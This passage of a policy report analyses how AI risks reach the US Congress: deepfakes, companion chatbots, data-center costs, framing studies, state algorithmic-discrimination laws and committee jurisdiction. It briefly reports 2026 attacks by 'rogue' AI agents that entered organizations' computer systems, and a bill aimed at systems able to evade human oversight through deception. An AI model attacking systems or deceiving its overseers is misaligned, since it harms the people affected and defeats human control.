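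The committee vote was unanimous, but senators still disagreed on a remedy. The bill would ban companion chatbots for minors and, to enforce the ban, require chatbots to verify every user's age. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups found the language too broad. Other senators then proposed less restrictive bills. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June as a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed requiring parental safeguards and forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm or carry on romances with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

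On June 29, 2026, the House instead passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 to 117, 11 votes more than the fast procedure required. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is the mildest part of the GUARD Act. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) explains that most of the dispute with the Senate predates chatbots. Senators want a "duty of care" requiring platforms to design their products with children's safety in mind. The Senate passed its version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House left the duty out. The two chambers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, and 44 state attorneys general warned that the House bill could weaken their power to protect children.

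Early in August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. News coverage through early December 2026 reported no floor vote on the GUARD Act. So children's use of chatbots has been raised at the federal level but not acted on.

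Legislators already had several remedies for chatbots, which they had developed for social media. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticizes them for simply transplanting age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which it argues did not work for social media. Whether or not those measures failed, borrowing them gave members of Congress a bill to attach chatbots to within months. It also drew chatbots into a dispute between the House and Senate that had gone on for years.

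States also acted, with nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by Ambrose's count. McQue reports that Google and other technology companies have been helping to write some of the state rules while seeking exemptions for key products. This is containment in Birkland's sense, and it suggests that the companies expect some of the bills to pass.

### Data centers

Data centers reached the agenda without a single triggering event, though monthly electricity bills came closest to being one. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) cites a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centers on energy prices, and 57 percent about the effect on water supplies. In a University of Massachusetts at Amherst poll of 1,000 people in late August 2026, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their community,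 including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats.

Electricity prices rise for many reasons, including fuel costs and the repair of old power lines, so people who blame data centers have to explain the connection. They argue that utilities build power plants and lines for a few enormous customers and spread the cost across everyone's bills. In Stone's terms this is an inadvertent cause, with a named beneficiary and a large building that is easy to photograph. Gold (2026), in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*, calls data centers the most visible symbol of voters' fears about AI and the power of large technology companies. Some voters who objected to data centers may therefore have been objecting to AI itself.

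Data centers also faced organized opposition. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that part of it began with Black environmental organizers who had fought this kind of development for years. Local groups like these can fill a zoning meeting long before a national organization has a position. They also work in many places at once, which makes the issue harder for any company to contain.

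Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, responded in Congress with a narrow bill that its supporters call the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would amend a 1978 law to require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Regulators would have to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but they could reject it. Gold explains that Congress cannot force them to adopt it because current law lets states ignore federal standards when they set electricity rates.

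Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52 to 0 in June. As introduced, it covered any customer with a high enough peak demand, which would have included steel mills. The committee limited it to facilities that mainly store and process data, and the American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups of large users dropped their objections. The House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. Evans and Castor were both in close races, as were many of the 35 Republican co-sponsors. The bill would also put into law parts of a voluntary pledge that more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed.

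Specialists doubted that the bill would change much. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected it to "largely reinforce" a shift that states had already begun. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, called the bill a useful show of support for the states' work but expected its direct effect to be limited. Even its supporters called it a "modest first start".

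The bill failed in the Senate, partly because it was so modest. Husted, the Ohio Republican leading the effort there, asked for quick passage without a vote and met an objection (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). On September 30 a motion to take the bill up won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Only four Democrats voted for it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a mandatory rule, which Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, had proposed in a bill over the summer. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before an election. Both explanations may be true, since a voluntary bill would have let Republicans claim credit for settling the question, and Democrats preferred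 their mandatory bill.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that favored limits won 40 of them. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) reports that 27 of these wins were measures voters approved and 13 were measures they defeated.

| What voters decided | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
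| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter-approval requirement or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Defeated a rezoning or another step toward a project | 6 |

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Six local measures earlier in 2026 had all gone against data centers too, and three more were scheduled for December.

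These ballot results are strong evidence of organized local opposition, but they overstate national opposition because measures reach a ballot mostly where people are already fighting over a project. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures, and nine of the results are nonbinding. Polls are a better guide to national opinion, and they show a clear majority against local data centers, though not close to 40 to 1.

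The effect on congressional elections is harder to judge. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who called Husted "the face of data centers", won Husted's Senate seat (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Husted lost even though he had sponsored the ratepayer bill, but Democrats did well in many races that day, so Brown might have won anyway.

### What the three had in common

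| | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Named teenagers who lobbied in person | Named children who died, and their parents | Households and neighbors |
| Culprit | People who post the images, and platforms that leave them up | Chatbot companies | Data center owners and utilities |
| Ready remedy | Removal on notice | Several, mostly from the debate over social media | Make large users pay for grid upgrades |
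| Organized support | Victims, the first lady, large platforms | Bereaved parents and child-safety groups | Local opponents, and candidates in close races |
| Cost to industry | Low | High for a ban on companions, low for disclosure | Very low in the House bill, high if mandatory |
| Furthest point in Congress | Law | Passed the House | Passed the House |

In all three cases, legislators could name a culprit, and someone had a proposal before attention surged. Data centers show that an issue can reach the agenda without individual victims and, at least when many people can see the harm for themselves, without a focusing event. A teenager's testimony may make it harder for legislators to vote no, but polls in close districts also have that effect.

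Cost to industry seems to matter most after a problem has reached the agenda. The House passed the two measures that would cost industry least, the Take It Down Act and the ratepayer bill, with a combined five votes against. But the ratepayer bill failed in the Senate because most Democrats thought it cost data centers too little. Despite its high cost to industry, the GUARD Act won a unanimous committee vote, though it has gone no further.

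All three problems reached the agenda, so incidents that met some of the same conditions but led to no federal law are a better test of which conditions matter.

### Incidents that led to no law

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash fits Birkland's definition better than anything in the three cases above. It was sudden and rare, it suggested that worse could follow, and everyone learned of it at once. Congress already had self-driving car bills under way, but they were meant to get more such cars onto the road, and no organized group had a stricter bill ready. The House had passed its version in 2017, the Senate never voted on its own, and both died at the end of 2018. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, so there was no long lawsuit to keep the case in the news. Prosecutors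 later charged the car's safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, but not the company. In Stone's terms, the death was blamed on one person's carelessness, which left Congress with little to fix.

Robert Williams's case fits the theory less well. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image of the thief. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the best-organized advocacy groups in the country, supported him. Members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2020 to stop federal agencies from using the technology, and Williams testified to a House subcommittee in July 2021. The case had a sympathetic victim, a clear culprit and a ready remedy, but Congress enacted no limit. The main difference was that a limit would have burdened police departments. They wanted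 to keep the software, and homicides had risen sharply since 2020, which made it a bad time to ask legislators to take it away.

Regulators could handle other incidents without Congress. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing robocall law covered AI voices, and it later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. A Senate committee approved a bill against deceptive AI in federal election advertising that May, but the full Senate never voted on it. Legislators who disliked restricting political speech could point out that the consultant had been punished under existing law. It was also hard to find victims to testify, since nobody could say who had stayed home because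 of a call.

By the end of September 2026, that year's attacks by AI agents had got only as far as a hearing. Hawley used it to argue that technology companies should be liable when their agents attack someone, and he promised a bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had identified whom to blame and begun to propose a remedy, but much of his own party and the White House opposed new regulation. The victims so far were mostly organizations whose computer systems the agents had entered, and no group had formed to represent them.

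## Does the framing of a risk decide whether legislators take it up?

At the Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, Josh Hawley treated the attacks as a question of corporate liability. He could have presented them as a threat to national security, which would have suggested a different remedy and attracted different allies. Political scientists call each of these a frame, a way of describing an issue that implies what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done.

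Framing seems to affect who joins a dispute over AI and whether the dispute divides the parties. The evidence that framing changes legislators' votes is much weaker, partly because the people who choose a frame usually have an interest in the outcome.

### One chatbot, four frames

Suppose a company sells the same chatbot to employers, schools and the general public. Legislators could hear about it in at least four ways.

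| Frame | The problem | Remedies it suggests | Likely allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic prize | Other places may get the jobs and profits | Research money, worker training, light regulation | Technology companies, universities |
| Contest with China | A rival power may build better systems first | Export controls on chips, or fewer rules for US companies | Defense officials, AI companies, members of both parties |
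| Civil rights | Employers use it to rank applicants, and it may mark down some groups | Bias tests, a duty to prevent discrimination | Civil rights and consumer groups, mostly Democratic legislators |
| Danger to children | It may encourage a lonely teenager to self-harm | Age checks, limits on companion features | Parents, state attorneys general, members of both parties |

All four descriptions could be accurate, but legislators don't have time to act on all of them, and choosing a frame partly means choosing a remedy. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, associates the economic frame with calls for training and research funding, and expects people who stress ethics to want stricter regulation.

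### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff tested whether the way an advocate presents AI affects how much attention legislators give it. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages, chosen at random, with a link and an invitation to a webinar.

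The six messages combined three strategies with two frames, technological competition and ethics. Some messages told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the arrest of Robert Williams, the Detroit man whom facial recognition software had misidentified. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

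Expert information raised legislative offices' engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff regard the two as equally effective. Engagement did not differ detectably between ethical and economic frames, whichever party the office belonged to. Offices responded more in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

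These percentages are relative. If 10 percent of the control group had engaged, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 13.4 percent, and most offices would still have ignored the email.

A click takes a second, and a staff member may have made it, but it does show that someone in a busy office thought the subject worth a look. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, which describes a similar experiment with Danish election candidates, defends the measure by arguing that politicians decide every day whether to open such emails. Still, a click doesn't show whether a legislator accepts the frame, let alone whether they would sponsor a bill. Someone might open the story of a wrongful arrest to prepare a rebuttal.

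A framing can also attract attention without winning support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story about AI could similarly get more clicks but reduce legislators' support.

### What Congress took from the public

Schiff's finding that public discussion of AI ethics did not influence Congress is based on 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 through 2019. He used keyword lists to sort the messages into three frames (innovation, ethics and competition), then tested whether members posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

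When public posting rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical fluctuation, members posted about 22 percent more than usual. The increase was 20 percent for messages about innovation alone, 13 percent for ethics and 4 percent for competition, but the last two were not distinguishable from chance.

The conclusion about ethics is less secure than the one about AI in general. Members posted only 413 messages about ethics in three years, so the estimate is imprecise, and an effect of 13 percent would be more than half the size of the one for innovation. With so few messages, a real influence could have gone undetected. The "public" here is also limited to people who used a technology hashtag. About 19 percent of their messages were about innovation and 5 percent about ethics, which is probably not how most voters would have divided their attention.

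Members of Congress became more interested in ethics anyway. The share of their messages about AI that focused on ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking innovation, while the share that focused on competition rose to about a quarter. Journalists, advocates or other members may have caused the shift.

Talking about ethics did not mean proposing ethical remedies, at least in the executive branch. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Innovation came up in 59 of them, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But nearly 96 percent of the events the documents cited as reasons to act were economic, technical or geopolitical. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest. Wrongful arrests and sexist hiring software hardly appeared, although the press had covered them.

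Most of the remedies were familiar, such as research funding, access to data and technical education. Where officials did address privacy or trust, they often justified it as a way to get more people to use AI. Schiff suggests that they found it easier to adopt ethical goals with a technical fix than goals such as reducing inequality, which would have required them to challenge the priority given to innovation. He coded the documents alone, with no second reader to check his judgments, but the gap between the 57 documents that mention ethics and the ten that mention a scandal, disaster or protest is too wide for coding errors to explain. Officials can therefore use a frame in nearly all their documents and still adopt few of the remedies associated with it.

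All of these data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame has become more popular since then, but he did not measure it separately, so we can infer little from his results about how Congress responds to warnings about extinction. The evidence for later years comes from hearings, executive orders and laws, where nobody assigned the frames at random.

### The contest with China

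*AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025), by a think tank analyst who opposes broad AI regulation, reports that the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI in Congress by 2025. It compares two Senate hearings. At the Judiciary Committee's hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing, audits and new federal agencies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation. The Commerce Committee's hearing in May 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". Its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry, and Altman said that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous".

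The comparison probably exaggerates how much Congress changed. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and Republicans in 2025, and different committees held the hearings. Four months after the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents whose children had died after conversations with chatbots, so senators were framing AI in very different ways in the same year.

Politicians can invoke the race with China against almost any proposed AI regulation by arguing that a rule that costs an AI company money also costs the country. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country is to win. The race can also be used to justify restrictions, such as limits on exports of advanced chips, so a chipmaker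 and a hawkish senator may both invoke it while disagreeing about those limits.

### How an AI issue becomes partisan

Early state legislation on AI often had support from both parties. To find out why, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four state laws enacted from 2019 to 2022 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Only about 2 percent of those invited to the survey took part, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented.

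When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to handle, 76 percent of Democratic and 70 percent of Republican legislators in the survey chose major concern. The parties disagreed more about remedies, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal regulation. The gap between the parties also depended on how AI was used. For police use, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 53 and 48 percent for personalized recommendations, such as those on social media.

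An Idaho law suggests how framing can affect whether legislators agree on a subject. In 2019 the state considered a bill on software that helps decide which defendants to release before trial. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and the bill would have required proof that it was not. An opponent called this a "solution in search of a problem". The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency, and legislators dropped the bias requirement but kept the public's right to inspect how the software worked. The revised bill passed unanimously.

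In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although one Republican defended it as a modest first step.

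Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. Some Republicans voted for a 2022 bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, including some who had opposed the insurance law. Racial discrimination was one of several concerns in that debate. Because the bill also covered schools, legislators did not have to treat it only as a dispute over policing.

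Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can set off a partisan split: how the problem is defined, which remedy is chosen, who testifies, and which established policy field advocates attach the issue to. They call the search for a favorable field "subsystem shopping". Advocates could easily move AI between fields because neither party yet owned the issue. Jacobson and colleagues think this is getting harder as AI becomes tied to subjects on which the parties already have positions, and as AI companies' lobbying becomes more organized.

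The study's cases support this account but don't isolate the effect of the frame. In Idaho the remedy became milder at the same time as the argument changed, so legislators may have voted for the bill because it was milder. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it leaves out any that failed because of a partisan frame.

### Algorithmic discrimination loses its place

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software puts people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended it. State study committees named it more often than any other risk in their reports from 2020 to 2025. In 2019, Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess their automated systems for bias. They have reintroduced it several times, but no committee has sent it to the full House or Senate.

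Colorado went further in April 2024, when legislators introduced a bill that would require companies that built or used high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems would also have to assess their impact, tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them, and offer a way to appeal (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The bill passed in four weeks. The final Senate vote was 28 to 7, and at least five Republicans voted for it, since Democrats held 23 seats. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 while expressing "reservations".

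Washington turned against such laws after Trump returned to office in January 2025. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked Colorado's law as an example of states putting "woke" ideology into AI, according to Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. In his December order, Trump presented this consumer protection law as a threat to accuracy, warning that it might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that an earlier order on the federal government's own AI had also contrasted accuracy with ideology.

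Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law did not expressly require anyone to embed ideological bias in a model. It did require companies to guard against unintended discrimination, and some ways of doing so would change a model's output. The two sides disagree about whether such a change would correct the output or distort it.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit and condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It had never intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

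Colorado replaced the law on May 14, 2026, before any of it took effect. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original, reports that legislators removed the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. People will still get notice of a decision, and some will be able to correct their data or ask for a human to reconsider. The state's older discrimination laws still apply, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Idaho made a similar change in 2019, when it dropped a test for bias and kept a right to information.

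The "woke" frame probably did more to make Colorado's law a federal target than to change the minds of the Democrats who ran the state's legislature and repealed it, because they had other reasons to act. Polis had doubted the law from the start. He called a special session in 2025 partly to amend it, and he supported the proposed federal moratorium. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original and the replacement, called the first law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time". Colorado also faced a lawsuit, and Trump's order had threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

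The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for ideological ends. Its notice still used Colorado's original law as an example (FTC, 2026). In Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a Denver lawyer who follows technology law predicted that states would move to subjects the parties agree on, including deepfakes, children's safety, companion chatbots and data centers.

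Even the milder law has met resistance from business. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least a year after publishing its final rules before applying them (Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In its letter, the Chamber complained about compliance costs, short deadlines and rules that go beyond the statute, and did not mention ideology.

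### Do frames only follow interests?

The Chamber's letter fits a more skeptical view, in which companies, parties and advocacy groups decide what they want and then choose a frame to suit it. On this view, legislators vote with their party and their organized supporters, and use the frame to explain their votes afterwards.

Much of the evidence fits the view that political and business interests affect which risks legislators take up. The R Street article attributes Altman's change of tone between 2023 and 2025 partly to a change of government. In Idaho, the leading supporter of transparency was the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. Those companies would have lost business if software had helped judges release more defendants without bail. In Colorado, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the 2021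 insurance law or asked for major changes. A year later, only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one from a security industry group and one from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Republicans may have been more willing to support that bill because fewer businesses objected, regardless of what anyone said about race.

Agreement on a frame does not determine how legislators vote either. Senators from both parties described companion chatbots as a danger to children but still proposed competing bills.

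The exemptions in Trump's December order are harder to explain on the skeptical view. An AI company that wants one national rule would gain from overriding state laws on children's chatbots as well as state laws on discrimination, yet in the order Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding child-safety laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state restrictions on safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). If company interests explained everything, child safety would have had no special protection. Parents are an interest group too, and voters sympathize with them, but they had no organized presence on chatbots until some of them framed their children's deaths as the result of a company's choices.

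An experiment could separate the two explanations better than more case studies. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, describes a suitable design in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. To test whether information changed legislators' positions, he briefed about 75 of them in a Southern state on real bills, choosing four of 16 at random for each legislator. He varied the information but not the frame. Researchers could brief half the legislators on an AI bill as a protection against discrimination and the other half on the same bill as a right to know how a decision was made. If both groups co-sponsored the bill at the same rate, the skeptics would have a strong case.

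## Which committee owns an AI risk, and what if none does?

The remedy that sponsors choose for an AI risk helps determine which committee handles it. Two bills on sexual deepfakes went to different Senate committees. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, went to Judiciary, and the Take It Down Act, which puts duties on platforms, went to Commerce.

A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may receive bills and legislate. No committee in Congress has jurisdiction over AI as a whole, so several can claim part of almost any AI risk. This overlap makes hearings easier to get but may make laws harder to pass.

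### How a bill gets a committee

House and Senate rules list the subjects that belong to each committee, usually 10 to 15. Many bills fit none of the lists, or several at once. King (1994) explains in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* that the Speaker formally refers House bills, but in practice the parliamentarians do it, within 24 hours. The parliamentarians are nonpartisan lawyers who often serve under several Speakers.

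The parliamentarians go by "the weight of the bill", choosing the committee whose existing subjects are closest to what the bill mostly does. Their choice then binds them on later bills on the same subject. One former staff director said, "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." King calls the jurisdiction that committees gain through these referrals common law jurisdiction, because it grows by precedent, as judge-made law does.

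Every bill has a committee, even one about a risk that nobody has legislated on before. But a neglected risk lacks a chair who sees it as the committee's business and will spend hearing time on it.

Since 1975 the House has also been able to send one bill to several committees, and it did so with 15 to 20 percent of bills in the years before King wrote. Each committee normally works only on the parts within its own subjects. Since 1995 the Speaker has usually named one primary committee and can set deadlines for the others. The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee, the one whose subject predominates.

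### How committees gain subjects

Committee jurisdictions can change even when the written rules don't, though many political scientists had assumed that jurisdictions hardly ever change because the rules hardly ever do. King studied the House Commerce Committee's hearings from 1947 through 1990. Just after Congress rewrote the lists of committee subjects in 1946, more than 90 percent of the committee's hearing activity on bills dealt with subjects on its list. By 1974, more than a third dealt with subjects not on it. Over the whole period the committee gained 133 subjects, about three a year. Of these, 110 came up in connection with a bill on something the committee already controlled.

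The committee gained control of public health step by step. In the 1790s it handled shipping, which led to bills on quarantine at seaports and to a federal hospital service. Steamboat boiler explosions killed 1,155 people on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, and the service built hospitals along the busiest rivers. When yellow fever and cholera struck later in the century, the service was the only federal health organization able to help, and the committee came to control health bills in general. King argues that one different referral a generation ago could have produced very different jurisdictions.

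The study covered Commerce because people on Capitol Hill considered it the most expansive committee in the House, so three new subjects a year is probably well above average. A committee with a narrow official list of subjects has fewer to which it can argue a new one is related. Formal reforms mostly confirmed what committees were already doing. After Congress added energy to the Commerce Committee's list in 1980, the share of the committee's activity outside the list fell from 35 to 15 percent in two years, because the list now covered much of its existing work.

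Reframing an issue can also bring in a new committee. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed a series of issues through committee hearings. They found significant bias in how particular committees treated an issue, and that new committees often claimed an issue as people redefined it. If AI follows the same pattern, a new frame could change which legislators decide, even if it changes no legislator's mind.

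Biotechnology is a close precedent for AI because it also has uses in many fields. In *Structure and Opportunity*, Sheingate (2006) studied 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than those with narrow ones. The effect varied widely, even within a single policy field. Sheingate concludes that attention depends on how well an issue fits the committee structure. AI hearings vary similarly. The House Education and Workforce Committee, for example, held a series of them despite its fairly narrow remit.

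### Who can claim which AI risk

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants limits on advanced AI, publishes a guide to committees for congressional staff. Its May 18, 2026 edition lists 15 committees, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The table matches committees to risks based on the agencies and laws the committees oversee. The row on jobs includes two committees that are not in the guide.

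| Risk | House committee | Senate committee | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other consumer products | Energy and Commerce | Commerce | Federal Trade Commission |
| Testing and standards for frontier models | Science | Commerce | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Department of Homeland Security |
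| Discrimination, copyright and crime | Judiciary | Judiciary | Justice Department, civil rights and copyright law |
| Exports of chips and models | Foreign Affairs | Banking | The bureau that licenses exports |
| Data centers and electricity | Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy policy |
| Jobs and workplaces | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Labor law |
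| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense policy and the NDAA |

Even 15 is an undercount. On September 17, 2025, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the future of AI, where Nicol Turner Lee presented written testimony (Turner Lee, 2025). That June, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had held an AI hearing, whose transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). A committee created to study competition with China will tend to see AI as part of that competition.

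The table has no row for loss of control because the committee responsible would depend on the remedy. In the House, a bill on voluntary testing would probably go to Science, one on licensing developers to Energy and Commerce, and one letting victims sue to Judiciary. The Foreign Affairs Committee addressed the subject through export controls when it approved the ENFORCE Act in the last Congress. The bill would have let the president require a license to export AI systems that threaten national security, including systems that could evade human oversight through deception. It would have done little about the same systems in the United States.

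The judiciary committees partly cover concentration of power because they handle antitrust law. Failures among interacting AI systems would be divided by industry, with trading programs going to the committees that handle finance and power grids to those that handle energy. No committee oversees an agency, program or statute close enough to AI welfare to support a claim to the subject. The parliamentarians would still refer a bill on AI welfare to some committee, but no chair would have much reason to want it.

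### Ten bills before one committee

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee marked up ten bills on AI and data centers. The committee oversees civilian research and two agencies that matter for AI: NIST, which sets technical standards, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research. The table draws on Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

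| What the bill would do | Agency | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Center on AI Standards and Innovation into law | NIST | 0 |
| Write voluntary guidelines on making federal data usable for training AI | NIST | 0 |
| Develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models | NIST | 0 |
| Support research and standards on the origin of digital content | NIST | 0 |
| Set up a voluntary program to track flaws in AI | NIST | 0 |
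| Improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use | NIST | 1 |
| Put a shared computing resource for AI researchers into law | NSF | 0 |
| Support AI literacy in schools | NSF | 1 |
| Expand AI education and workforce training | NSF | 0 |
| Train people to build trustworthy AI systems | NSF | 0 |

All ten bills fall within the committee's powers, and none would impose a binding safety rule on an AI company. Several cover subjects that caused bitter fights elsewhere in Congress, but these bills treat deepfakes as a question of how to trace digital content, data centers as a question of measurement, and the dangers of frontier models as a matter for a testing center.

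The match alone proves little, since a committee normally gets only the bills that fit its subjects. Jay Obernolte's broader proposal is more telling. Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bills on the center and the computing resource, was also leading a draft framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined those two measures with safety provisions for frontier models, monitoring of AI's effects on work, and preemption of many state AI laws. The framework was not part of the markup. In July, members introduced a separate bill requiring audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, drawn from a broader measure called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By mid-September a bill with incident reports and outside audits had cleared a committee, so such rules could advance,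 but they needed a different bill.

Jurisdiction may not be the only reason the ten bills were mild. Preemption divided the parties, and leaving it out made unanimous votes easier. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill to have NIST study how data centers' demand for energy and water affects nearby communities. The topic was well within the committee's jurisdiction, but she said the majority threatened to pull the bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it.

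The committee also could not decide how much money the testing center would get, because the appropriations committees make that decision. The bill on the center would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, and Obernolte proposed an amendment raising that to $100 million, then withdrew it. An authorization only permits spending. For fiscal 2026, Congress had given the center at most $10 million.

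### More doors or more vetoes

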